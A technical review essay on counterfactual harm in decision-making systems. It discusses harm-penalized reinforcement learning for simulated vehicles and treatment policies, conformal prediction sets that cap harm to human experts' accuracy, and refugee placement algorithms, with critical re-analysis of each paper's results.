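A common training method keeps raising the penalty for collisions as long as the agent keeps colliding. If a vehicle sometimes starts too fast and too close to a wall to stop, no policy can prevent every collision, so the penalty keeps growing and learning becomes unstable. Designers often avoid this by starting every training run from a safe position, but the agent then gets little practice near danger. Vaskov and colleagues instead penalize only the safety violations the agent causes or makes worse.

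Let $G_t$ be the largest discounted violation after step $t$ under the agent's policy, where zero or less means that the agent stays safe. Let $\tilde G_t$ be the largest violation expected if the default policy took over at step $t$. The harm at that step is

$$H_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;G_t-\max\{0,\tilde G_t\}\}\big].$$

The constraint requires the expected maximum of the discounted $H_t$ over the course to be zero, which amounts to a harm cap of zero. The training algorithm enforces this constraint by adjusting a harm weight λ.

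Suppose a rover is travelling at 6 metres per second towards a wall 4 metres away, and the default is to brake as hard as possible. With a friction coefficient of 1, braking stops it in about 1.8 metres, so any crash counts as harm. With a coefficient of 0.3, it needs about 6.1 metres, so a crash counts as harm only if it is worse than the one that would have happened with braking. Because of the inner maximum, the agent can leave a smaller margin than the default would, as long as it stays safe. If braking would leave 2 metres to spare and the agent passes with half a metre, there is no harm.

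The long horizon matters because a vehicle can lose the ability to stop in time well before a collision. A stepwise comparison could find no harm when the vehicle speeds up, because it hasn't hit anything yet, and no harm at impact, because braking may no longer help.

Vaskov and colleagues calculate the counterfactual by replaying the simulator. At each state the agent visits, the algorithm runs the default policy for the next four or five steps with the same random noise, then uses a learned estimate for the rest. The researchers already know the structural causal model because it consists of the simulator's equations, so they don't have to guess how the agent's outcome and the default policy's outcome are correlated. On a real road, they would have to infer the noise, including how slippery the surface was.

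They chose a default policy over the default utility of Beckers and colleagues because a designer would have to work out a suitable default utility from the vehicle's dynamics. Richens and colleagues also object that the default-utility definition is intractable except in simple causal models with few variables.

### The rover and the tractor-trailer

Vaskov and colleagues test the constraint on two simulated tasks. In the first, a rover drives through a U-shaped corridor with uncertain friction, and the default policy brakes and steers towards the centre. In the second, a tractor parks a trailer whose wheelbase it cannot observe, and the default policy brakes without turning the wheel. The default policy fails to prevent a violation for 50% of the rover's starting states and 22% of the tractor's.

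The table compares five of the ten constraints tested. Success means that the agent reaches the goal safely from a state where the default policy would have stayed safe.

| What the constraint limits | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Tractor: success | Tractor: harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of a violation, training from safe starts only | 96% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Average violation, compared with the default's average | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
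| Expected violation, compared with the default's at each state | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Size of counterfactual harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

The second constraint does badly in the parking task because it compares averages over all starting states. If the default policy crashes from 22% of them, the agent can meet the constraint by crashing equally hard from a different 22%. The third constraint compares the policies at each state but still averages over the noise. An agent that crashed only on slippery surfaces would satisfy it if the default policy crashed equally often and equally hard on dry ones.

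One of the two harm constraints gives the best result in each task, but which one differs between tasks. Limiting the size of harm gives the rover no advantage over ordinary training from safe starts, and limiting the probability of harm makes the tractor cause slightly more harm than ordinary training does. Vaskov and colleagues explain that avoiding all harm in the parking task can require braking at exactly the maximum rate, which their learning algorithm rarely tries. This explanation is plausible, but a designer would still have to try both constraints to find the better one. Even the best policies cause harm in 2% and 11% of runs, although the constraint is meant to prevent all harm.

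The result also depends on how good the default policy is. If the default is to brake, and braking would cause a collision that swerving could avoid, the agent can have the same collision without its action counting as harmful. The constraint therefore gives the agent no reason to learn a better manoeuvre, though it doesn't prevent it from doing so. The agent trained to limit the size of harm sometimes stayed safe where the default policy failed.

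The extra computation added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor. The increase would be larger where simulation is slow or an action's consequences take many steps to appear.

### A penalty on the harm rate at each step

Li and colleagues use recorded data instead of a simulator and penalize stepwise harm. They motivate the penalty with an example of four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but surgery does worse than medication in half of the eight cases. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total only to 18 + 11 = 29 and reduces the harm rate from one half to one quarter.

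Their agent maximizes the discounted sum of

$$Y_t-\lambda H(X_t,A_t),$$

where $Y_t$ is the outcome at step $t$ and $H(x,a)$ is the harm rate of action $a$ among patients in state $x$, compared with a reference action. At the second step in the example, surgery raises the average outcome by a quarter of a point and harms half of the patients. The agent therefore switches to medication once λ exceeds 0.5.

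This λ is the number of outcome points the agent will give up to avoid harming one patient at one step. Its meaning therefore depends on the outcome scale, unlike that of the weight on expected harm, which is a pure ratio. Li and colleagues also give a version that penalizes the harm value instead.

The reference can be a policy instead of a fixed action. Li and colleagues then compare the agent's action with the one the reference policy would take in the same state. This policy-relative harm is still stepwise, because the comparison starts from the state the agent has led the patient into. In the earlier drug example, the comparison would be between damaged patients on the drug and damaged patients on standard care, and would again show no harm.

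### Adjusting the data before training

The method has two stages. The first stage estimates the mean and spread of outcomes for each state and action. It then converts these estimates into harm rates, using the Gaussian copula formula and an assumed correlation, and subtracts λ times the harm rate from each recorded outcome.

Suppose patients in some state average 6 points on a new drug and 5 on the reference drug, with a standard deviation of 2 on each. The adjustment at λ = 5 depends heavily on the assumed correlation.

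| Correlation | Harm rate of the new drug | Average after the penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 36% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 6.0 |

If the two drugs have the same effect on later states, the agent chooses the reference drug in the first two cases and the new drug in the third. The reference drug has no penalty, since it cannot do worse than itself. A programmer has to set this penalty to zero separately, because at any correlation below 1 the formula would give the reference drug a harm rate of 50%.

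The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm for learning from recorded data. It estimates $Q(x,a)$, the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It starts with an arbitrary guess, such as zero. In each round it adds the adjusted outcome to γ times the highest current estimate for the next state, then fits a new $Q$ to these sums. After the last round, the agent chooses the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. The adjustment changes only the recorded outcomes, so a designer can use it with other learning algorithms.

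### What the two bounds guarantee

Li and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the penalized objective. The bound adds the errors from the estimated harm rates, the limited data used to fit $Q$, and the initial guess. The error from the initial guess shrinks with every round, but the other two grow with the agent's horizon. At γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the harm-rate error by 100 and the fitting error by 1,000, apart from other constants. The printed bound omits λ from the harm-rate term, although the reward multiplies any error in the harm rate by λ.

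The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and what followed, that outcomes are bounded, and that the data cover the relevant states and actions well. It also assumes that $Q$ is a linear function of known features and stays linear after each update. The experiments use a small neural network, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

The hardest condition to meet is that the estimated harm rate is close to the true rate in every state. More data improves the estimated means and spreads but can't correct a wrong correlation.

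A second theorem bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best penalized policy. It requires that few states have two actions that are almost equally good, because small errors can reverse the choice between them. The theorem does not limit harm itself. If the best penalized policy at the chosen λ harms 20% of patients at each step, a learned policy that also harms 20% has no excess harm.

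### Simulated patients with known outcomes

Li and colleagues can measure harm directly in simulations because they know both potential outcomes. The table gives their results for a linear model with 1,000 patients and 20 steps. Harm in the table is the average size of the loss, although training penalized the harm rate.

| λ | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.304 | 0.126 |
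| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

A small penalty reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by 2%. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the outcome by another 43% without reducing harm, and the resulting policy scored lower than choosing actions at random (1.548). Li and colleagues describe the loss in outcome at λ = 0.5 as slight, but their supplementary figures show the slight loss at λ = 0.1 instead. The trade-off at high weights was better in a nonlinear model, where λ = 0.9 reduced harm by 64% and the outcome by 11%.

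The linear model also illustrates the weakness of stepwise harm. Each patient has a state variable $X$, and treatment changes the current outcome by $-0.6X$ but always raises the next value of $X$ by 0.3. Treatment is therefore harmful at a given step only when $X$ is positive. But untreated patients with a higher $X$ do better, so treatment that harms a patient now may benefit them later. Some of the harm that the penalty removes is probably temporary, like the harm from the operation that leaves the patient better off within a year.

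### The HIV study

Li and colleagues then apply the method to 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly records over 60 months. They call the dataset real-world, but Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022), in *The Health Gym*, generated it with a neural network trained to imitate the records of real people in a European database.

The agent chooses among four groups of treatments, one of which is the reference. The base drug combinations are divided into two groups, as are the options for an additional class of drugs called NNRTIs, and each treatment group pairs one of each. Every base option is an active drug combination, so harm here means doing worse than on another treatment, not worse than without treatment. The grouping also blurs the comparison, because the four NNRTI options are three drugs and "not applied", so one of the two NNRTI groups combines patients on a drug with patients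 on none.

The table gives the average outcome score and the estimated harm rate for each λ and assumed correlation.

| λ | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.063, 26.8% | 6.063, 26.8% | 6.063, 26.8% |
| 3 | 5.324, 12.2% | 5.317, 12.6% | 5.701, 13.0% |
| 5 | 5.112, 8.1% | 5.085, 10.9% | 5.246, 11.3% |
| 7 | 5.095, 6.5% | 4.901, 6.5% | 5.066, 7.7% |

With a correlation of zero and λ = 5, the harm rate falls by 70%, from 26.8% to 8.1%, and the outcome falls by 16%. Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable, which seems generous, though the penalized policy still scores well above the treatments in the records, which score 3.345 with a harm rate of 38.3%. The harm rates are shares of monthly decisions, so over 60 months the penalty reduces harmful months per patient from about 16 to about five. These rates don't measure how many patients end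 up worse off overall.

The reduction in harm is probably overstated, because the same kind of estimated harm rate is used to train and evaluate the policy. The penalty steers the agent towards actions with low estimated harm, and some of those estimates will be low by mistake. Scoring the policy with the same estimates repeats the mistakes. Evaluating it with a harm model fitted to a separate set of patients would be a better test, although the result would still depend on the assumed correlation.

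The harm rates in the top row don't change with the correlation, and neither do the scores for random treatment and for the recorded treatments. Li and colleagues don't explain this, but they seem to have varied the correlation only in training. Varying it in scoring too could change the harm rates a lot. If every patient had a harm rate of 26.8% at a correlation of zero, and outcomes were equally spread under both treatments, the formula would give about 19% at a correlation of 0.5 and zero at 1.

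The unpenalized policy scores higher than the penalized one in five of the nine comparisons, even on the penalized objective (the outcome minus λ times the harm rate). At λ = 5, the unpenalized policy scores 4.72 and the penalized policies score between 4.54 and 4.71. This check is rough because training discounts later months and the printed evaluation formulas do not, but it suggests that the learned policies are somewhat worse than the best available.

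The evaluation also doesn't account for how the new policy's earlier choices would have changed a patient's later health. It selects the months in which the patient's recorded treatment matched the policy's choice and weights them by how rare that treatment was, which corrects only for the choice made in each month. The scores therefore measure the new policy's decisions for patients in the states that past treatment produced.

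Hidden factors are also a concern. Kuo, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enriching Data Science and Health Care Education* that doctors change HIV drugs for reasons such as viral resistance, side effects and pregnancy. They also note that the dataset leaves out age, other illnesses and other medication. If those factors influenced both the choice of drugs and the patient's health, the estimated effects of treatment could be wrong at any correlation. The study shows that the method can run on data of realistic size, but it is weak evidence that the resulting policy would harm fewer patients.

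### Language-model agents

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train language-model agents with a counterfactual harm term. The closest is *RLVP* (2026), which rewards an agent for its final result and separately penalizes violations of rules that a program can check. It compares such rules to a ban on calling customers outside business hours, which has no bearing on whether a billing dispute gets resolved. The penalty cut a small model's harmful actions about sixfold on a benchmark where the model rarely succeeded with or without it. However, the method penalizes violations regardless of what would have happened otherwise, so it has no default action for comparison and doesn't measure counterfactual harm.

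*Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidelines for its language model Claude, which list an action's counterfactual impact among the factors to weigh, for example when a user requests freely available information. Claude is meant to use judgment to weigh this impact along with severity, breadth and responsibility. The guidelines don't define a default or a numerical penalty.

A harm penalty would be hard to define for a language model because its actions are implicit in the text it writes. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that this often makes counterfactuals about individual tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, inadequate. They propose reasoning about higher-level features of an action instead, and test the idea on text-based games and text generation. They aim to analyse and evaluate agents, not to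 train them to avoid harm.

Vaskov and colleagues' replay method might still suit an agent whose environment can be reset, such as a coding agent in a sandbox. The designer could restore an earlier state and run a default policy from there. She would first have to decide whether that policy should refuse the task, ask the user for guidance or do nothing, and her choice would change which actions count as harmful.

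## Prediction sets that limit harm to a human expert's accuracy

The agents described so far choose actions themselves. An AI system can also cause harm when a human expert makes the final decision, by leading her to a worse answer than she would have given alone. The default action is then to let her work without the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, cap this harm for systems that narrow down the answers an expert may give.

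### Choosing from a shorter list

Many decision support systems suggest a single answer, and the expert has to judge when to trust it. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system that instead gives the expert a set of possible labels, called a prediction set, and makes her choose one of them, so she doesn't have to judge when to trust the system. She can do better than she would alone because the system has removed some wrong labels.

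Requiring people to choose from the prediction set seems to improve their accuracy. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict version of the system, which had this requirement, with a lenient one that encouraged people to choose from the set but let them give another label. People were more accurate with the strict version.

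The set comes from a classifier, a program that gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The system includes the label with the highest score and every other label that scores at least 1 − τ, where τ is the threshold. Suppose the classifier gives a blurred photograph 0.60 for dog, 0.25 for cat, 0.10 for bear and very little for anything else. With τ = 0.7, the set contains only "dog". With τ = 0.8, it also contains "cat", and with τ = 0.9, it contains "bear" as well. With τ = 1, it contains every label, so the expert is in effect working alone.

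If the animal is a bear and the threshold τ is 0.8, an expert who would have recognized it has to give a wrong answer. A higher τ makes this rarer but leaves her more wrong labels to rule out.

Average accuracy does not show how often such losses occur. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study of a Google tool that offers sets of possible skin conditions. In the study, the tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases, but that figure does not measure how many correct diagnoses became wrong because of the tool.

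### The same average from two directions

Straitouri and colleagues count a case as harmful if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. The average harm at threshold τ is therefore a harm rate:

$$H(\tau)=P(\text{right alone and wrong with the system}).$$

To define harm, Straitouri and colleagues start with the answer the expert gave alone and ask whether she would have done worse with the system. Richens and colleagues make the comparison in the opposite order, starting with the answer she gave using the system and asking whether she would have done better alone.

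Suppose 100 similar images would turn out as follows.

| | Right with the system | Wrong with the system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right alone | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong alone | 15 | 5 |

Under the first definition, each of the 15 wrong answers the expert gives with the system has a harm of 10/15, or about 0.67, because the expert would have been right without the system on ten of those images. All other answers have a harm of zero. Under the second definition, each of the 80 right answers the expert gives without the system has a harm of 10/80, or 0.125. The totals, 15 × 10/15 and 80 × 10/80, both equal 10, so the average harm is 10% under either definition.

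A hospital investigating a wrong diagnosis made with the system would want the first individual figure, while one deciding whether to introduce the system could apply the second to its past diagnoses.

Average harm is the same under both definitions, so an estimate of it from answers experts previously gave on their own is valid under either. An assumption about how experts respond to prediction sets, rather than the choice of definition, lets a designer make this estimate without deploying the system and possibly harming someone. Straitouri and colleagues attribute this advantage to their definition and therefore consider it more practical.

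### When the true label stays in the set

The system can harm an expert's accuracy by excluding the true label, or by including it and still leading her to choose a different one.

Answers the expert gave alone are enough to measure the first kind. An expert who must choose from a set without the true label will be wrong, so each past case in which she was right alone and the set would have excluded the true label counts as harm. The allergy test in the two-treatment example identified the harm rate in the same way.

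To rule out the second kind, Straitouri and colleagues assume counterfactual monotonicity. Take two sets that both contain the true label, one of which is part of the other. The assumption is that an expert who would choose correctly from the larger set would also choose correctly from the smaller one. Working alone is the same as choosing from the set of all labels, so an expert who is right alone stays right whenever the set includes the true label. The harm rate is then

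$$H(\tau)=P(\text{right alone and true label excluded}),$$

which a designer can estimate from solo answers.

The assumption is plausible because removing wrong options usually makes a choice easier. It could fail if the expert treats the set as evidence. Someone who is fairly sure she sees a bear may be shown only "bear" and "dog", take this as a sign that a dog is likely, and change her mind. No experiment can rule this out, because the same person would have to judge the same image with and without the set under otherwise identical conditions, and her first answer would influence her second.

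### The weaker assumption

Interventional monotonicity is the same claim, but about success rates instead of individuals. It holds if, for any image, people who choose from a smaller set containing the true label are right at least as often as people who choose from a larger one. Researchers can test this by giving different people different sets.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the assumption with answers people gave using sets of different sizes. They had too few answers per image to compare success rates on each one, so they grouped images that had the same true label and were similarly difficult. They also ran the comparison separately for more and less competent participants. People were more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images. This is good evidence for the general pattern, but the assumption has to hold for every image, and group averages can hide exceptions.

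The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm rate:

$$P(\text{right alone, label excluded})\le H(\tau)\le P(\text{right alone, label excluded})+P(\text{wrong alone, label included}).$$

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the harm rate equals the lower bound. The upper bound adds a term for cases where the expert picks a wrong label from a set that contains the true one.

Suppose 90 out of 100 people would identify an image correctly on their own, and the prediction set includes the true label. Interventional monotonicity guarantees that at least 90 would be right with the set, so at most ten would be wrong. But those ten could all be people who would have been right alone, if the ten who would have been wrong alone are now right. The system could therefore harm up to ten people, the same number who would have been wrong without it.

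The upper bound stays large even when the system can't do any harm. With τ = 1, every set contains every label, so using the system is the same as working alone and the true harm rate is zero. The first term is also zero because no label is excluded. The second term is the share of answers the expert gets wrong when working alone, because every set includes the true label. In the study described below, people working alone were right on 77% of the images at one noise level, so the upper bound at τ = 1 was 23%.

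Lowering the threshold may not reduce the bound. When the system drops the true label of an image, the first term rises by the share of people who would be right alone, and the second falls by the share who would be wrong. If those shares are equal, the bound stays the same. This seems to have happened with the VGG19 classifier, for which Straitouri and colleagues report an upper bound of about 23% at every threshold. With only the top label in each set, VGG19 would exclude the true label on 15% of the images, and people must have been right alone on about half of these. An expert given only one label is always right when that label is the true one, so the harm rate with one-label sets is about 8%, roughly a third of the upper bound.

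A designer could tighten the bound somewhat. If only 30% of people identify an image correctly on their own, the bound allows for harm to 70% of people, although at most 30% have a correct answer to lose. The general bounds on harm discussed earlier would lower the 70% to 30%. The designer could also set the harm to zero whenever the prediction set contains every label.

The larger problem is that the upper bound also counts cases in which the system helps. When an expert who would be wrong alone gets the answer right with the system, the set must contain the true label, so the case adds to the second term. The upper bound is therefore at least as large as the improvement in accuracy. A system that raises accuracy by 8 percentage points would exceed a 5% cap on this bound even if it harmed nobody.

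### Turning the cap into a count

Straitouri and colleagues choose a threshold using conformal risk control, which is related to the conformal policy learning described earlier. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Conformal Risk Control* to keep the average loss below a chosen level without assuming anything about the classifier's accuracy.

The designer collects $n$ calibration cases in which an expert worked alone and the true label is known. For each threshold, she counts the cases in which the expert was right and the set would have excluded the true label. If this count is $k(\tau)$, she picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

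$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where α is the harm cap. With 199 calibration cases, a 5% cap allows nine harmful cases, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%. A 1% cap allows only one. The table shows how this might work with invented counts.

| Threshold τ | Harmful cases out of 199 | (Cases + 1)/200 | Meets a 5% cap | Meets a 1% cap |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14 | 7.5% | No | No |
| 0.80 | 9 | 5.0% | Yes | No |
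| 0.90 | 4 | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| 0.98 | 1 | 1.0% | Yes | Yes |

If these were the only options, the designer would choose 0.80 for a 5% cap and 0.98 for a 1% cap. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, she could not certify a 1% cap, because even a count of zero gives a figure above 1%. In that case, the original method falls back on the largest possible set, which here means the expert works alone.

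The added 1 stands for the next case, which the rule counts as harmful because its outcome is unknown. Suppose the designer also knew that case's outcome and chose the lowest threshold at which no more than a share α of all $n+1$ cases were harmful. The next case is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is harmful would be at most α. The actual rule always counts the next case as harmful, so it never picks a lower threshold than this. A higher threshold only adds labels to the sets, so it can't increase this kind of harm.

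### One calibration sample at a time

This cap, like the one in conformal policy learning, holds only on average over the calibration samples the designer might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample may allow more harm than the cap. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this limitation for the method in general.

If the harm rate falls smoothly as the threshold rises, the threshold chosen from 199 cases has a true harm rate above 5% in about 46% of samples. Most would exceed 5% only slightly, but a threshold with a true rate of 6% would pass the test in about 24% of samples. A designer who wants more confidence that the threshold from her own sample keeps the harm rate within 5% can allow fewer harmful cases. Allowing four instead of nine would cut the chance of exceeding 5% to about 3%.

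The theorem in Straitouri and colleagues' paper guarantees only that harm stays within the cap on average, so they overstate the result when they write that the thresholds at or above the chosen one are exactly those that keep harm within the cap. In their earlier paper, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used a guarantee that holds with high probability for the sample actually drawn, because their search for the most accurate threshold needed more than an average guarantee.

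The cap also applies to an average over experts, and the most accurate experts have the most correct answers to lose. Suppose the system excludes the true label on 5% of images, regardless of who is looking at them. An expert who is right 98% of the time when working alone would lose a correct answer on 4.9% of images, and one who is right 60% of the time would lose one on 3%. A hospital that calibrated the system on its average doctor could therefore exceed the cap for its best one. It could avoid this by calibrating separately for each doctor, if it had enough diagnoses that each had made alone.

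Under the weaker assumption, the designer must cap the upper bound instead, and the counting rule no longer works directly because the first term of the bound falls as the threshold rises, but the second rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can exceed the cap by almost any amount if a loss does not consistently fall. Straitouri and colleagues therefore divide the cap between the two terms. With a 30% cap, a designer could allow 5% for excluded labels, which sets a minimum threshold, and 25% for the other term, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no threshold satisfies both.

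Recent methods can handle losses that both rise and fall, but they would not solve the main problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps and shows that the second requires only that the algorithm be stable, which a steadily falling loss guarantees. This might remove the need to divide the cap, but the upper bound for VGG19 would still be about 23%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) discusses an older remedy that replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any above it. Here the modified loss would count every case in which the expert was wrong when working alone, since the largest set always includes the true label, so the modified bound could never fall below the expert's own error rate.

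### Two studies with noisy photographs

Straitouri and colleagues tested the rule on two collections of human answers. One of them, ImageNet16H, contains 32,431 answers that 145 people gave without assistance. These people looked at distorted versions of 1,200 photographs and chose among 16 labels, such as bear, bottle and oven. The researchers left out the highest of the four noise levels because people did poorly on it.

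Nobody in this dataset had used a prediction set, so the researchers used a statistical model of human mistakes to predict how accurate people would be with one. They tried five classifiers. They used 10% of the images for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

ImageNet16H-PS contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used prediction sets. It covers one noise level and one classifier, VGG19, but includes every set that the classifier could produce for each image, so accuracy with the system could be calculated from real answers. The model's predictions of accuracy differed somewhat from these results but followed the same trend.

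In both studies, every system with a threshold below 1 caused some harm, and the thresholds that the rule accepted usually kept harm within the cap. The rule often rejected thresholds that would also have met the cap, but it rejected fewer of them with more calibration data.

These results are weaker evidence about harm than they may seem, because both studies calculated harm by assuming counterfactual monotonicity. They tested whether the rule limits the share of cases in which a person answers correctly without the set but the set excludes the true label, not whether people who were correct without the set also made mistakes when it included the true label.

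The studies also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. At the noise level used in both, the most accurate systems did not meet a 1% cap on harm. An expert team that insisted on the cap would have to accept a less accurate system, much as a hospital with a harm penalty may choose a drug with fewer survivors. But the conflict appears slight. The most accurate thresholds had a harm rate close to 1%, according to an appendix, and the trade-off was minimal on less noisy images.

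A small cap on harm is much harder to guarantee under the weaker assumption. Straitouri and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used this assumption in their experiment, but they acknowledge that the gap between the upper and lower bounds was often large. For VGG19, the upper bound was about 23% at every threshold, so a designer could rarely certify a cap much below 23%. In practice, a designer who wants a 1% or 5% cap has to rely on the stronger assumption, which nobody can test.

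Everyday photographs are also a limited test of a method intended for doctors and judges. Straitouri and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis as a next step, and they note that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) divides the results of a yes-or-no diagnosis by whether the AI changed the answer, so a cancer the clinician would have found unaided is counted separately from one she would have missed anyway. A hospital could then give a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm, although it would still need to estimate what the clinician would have decided alone.

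### When the expert answers first

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, which doesn't require guessing what the expert would have said. The expert first proposes a set of labels, and the AI then removes some and adds others. Harm means that the AI removes a true label the expert had proposed. Both sets are recorded for every case, so the designer can count this harm directly once the true label is known, without either monotonicity assumption.

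The designer sets the largest share of correct proposals that the AI may spoil and the smallest share of missed labels that it must recover. Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets meeting both targets come from two thresholds on the same score, one for labels the expert proposed and one for labels she did not. They choose the first threshold by applying a counting rule like the one above to past cases in which the expert's set contained the true label, and the second by applying it to past cases in which her set did not.

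The researchers tested the method on the noisiest ImageNet16H images, using the two labels that people chose most often for each image as the human set. These sets contained the true label for 80 out of 100 images. The AI was allowed to remove the true label from 5% of the sets that contained it and had to add it to 70% of the sets that lacked it, so for every 100 images it removed about four true labels and added about 14. (The paper's table lists the 70% as the allowed failure rate, but the reported results fit a success rate.) The final sets contained the true label for 90 out of 100 images and averaged 1.49 labels instead of two. Sets made by the AI alone averaged 1.65 labels when they contained the true label equally often.

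The improvement in the sets is clear, but the test did not measure harm to decisions, because nobody chose a final answer from the combined sets. The human sets also pooled several people's answers, so they may be better than one expert's proposal.

Experts may also change how they work as they get used to the system, for example by proposing fewer labels because they expect the AI to add the rest. Past cases are then a poor guide to new ones. Noorani and colleagues offer a version that adjusts the thresholds after each case, loosening them after an error and tightening them slightly otherwise. Over many cases, the error rates approach their targets however the experts behave. This works only if the true label becomes known after each case, which may take months in medicine and may never happen in court.

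Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend this version to conversations in which a person and an AI exchange several proposals. The user decides what counts as harm. It could mean that the AI's set omits a correct answer from the person's latest proposal, for example, or one that she has proposed twice in a row. After $T$ problems, the share of problems with such an error is at most

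$$\varepsilon+\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T},$$

where ε is the target and η controls how far the thresholds move after each problem. With η = 0.1 and a 5% target, the limit is 16% after 100 problems and about 6% after 1,000. Early users therefore have much less protection than the target suggests.

The study also recorded how people used the AI's sets. Fifty participants completed 1,000 trials in which they saw an image for one second and estimated how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers. They looked at the image again for half a second, saw the AI's set, which they could ignore, and revised their range. In the group with a 5% harm target, participants whose first range was correct abandoned the right answer in 5.1% of trials without a harm error and in 35.3% with one.

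The difference suggests that omitting a correct answer misleads people, but image difficulty may explain part of it. The AI probably omits the right answer more often on difficult images, where people are also more likely to change their minds. The comparison between groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned participants at random. People in a group with a 30% harm target abandoned correct answers more often than those with the 5% target.

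The 5.1% is also a reason to doubt counterfactual monotonicity, which implies that sets containing the true label cause no harm. These people had the right answer, saw a set that included it, and still switched to a wrong one. The figure doesn't test the assumption directly, because they might have switched after a second look at the image even without the AI, and because they could choose labels outside the set, which the strict system doesn't allow. But with a 1% cap, even a small amount of harm from sets containing the true label would matter.

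Other extensions aim to improve performance rather than limit harm. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues used an AI agent to restrict the actions that players could take at each step of a wildfire game. In a study with 1,600 participants, players with this support did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the AI agent. These are averages, so some players may still have done worse than they would have alone. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the original system to several experts who choose from prediction sets, again to improve accuracy.

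All the prediction sets described here are for a true label that doesn't depend on the expert's answer. A photograph of a bear shows a bear even if the expert calls it a dog. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) addresses cases where the outcome does depend on the action, such as medical treatment, and constructs a separate set of possible outcomes for each action. If a system gave a doctor a shortlist of treatments instead of diagnoses, nobody would later learn which treatment would have been best for the patient. Counting harmful cases would then require assumptions about unobserved outcomes, which aren't needed when the correct diagnosis is known.

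### Placing refugees where they can find work

Some of the same researchers studied harm from a system that replaces the human decision-maker. Resettlement agencies have begun to use algorithms that predict each refugee's chance of finding a job in each location, then choose the placements under which the most refugees are predicted to find jobs. In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) ask whether a group of refugees would have done worse under such an algorithm than under the agency's earlier policy, the default.

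They count harm to the group as a whole. If 60 out of 100 refugees found work under the earlier policy and 62 would have done so under the algorithm, the group is not harmed, even if ten of the original 60 would not have found work under the algorithm. Gains to some people can cancel losses to others, which is not allowed when harm is totaled over individuals using the definition of Richens and colleagues.

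Lee and colleagues give a condition that rules out harm for past groups: the algorithm may change the location only of refugees who did not find a job. These refugees have no job to lose, so moving them can't harm any individual or lower the total number employed. This assumes that a refugee's chance of finding work doesn't depend on who else lives there, which could fail if newcomers compete for the same jobs.

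An agency can't apply the condition to a new group, because it doesn't know who will find work. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest changes to the predictions for past groups that would have made the algorithm satisfy the condition. They then train a neural network to make similar changes for new groups.

They had no access to real refugee data, so they tested the method on 5,000 synthetic groups of 100 refugees and ten US states. The original predictions were 60% too high for half of the states and 60% too low for the other half. The default policy started with the best placements and shuffled a share of them at random. The table gives the percentage of test groups harmed by three versions of the algorithm.

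| Share of default placements shuffled | True job chances | Original predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| 25% | 23.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| 50% | 13.6 | 41.0 | 33.9 |
| 75% | 9.2 | 24.8 | 22.9 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 15.6 | 16.0 |

Harm becomes less common further down the table mainly because the default gets worse. The adjustment helps when the earlier policy was fairly good, because that policy's results then contain useful information about where people find work. The adjustment makes almost no difference when the earlier placements were completely shuffled.

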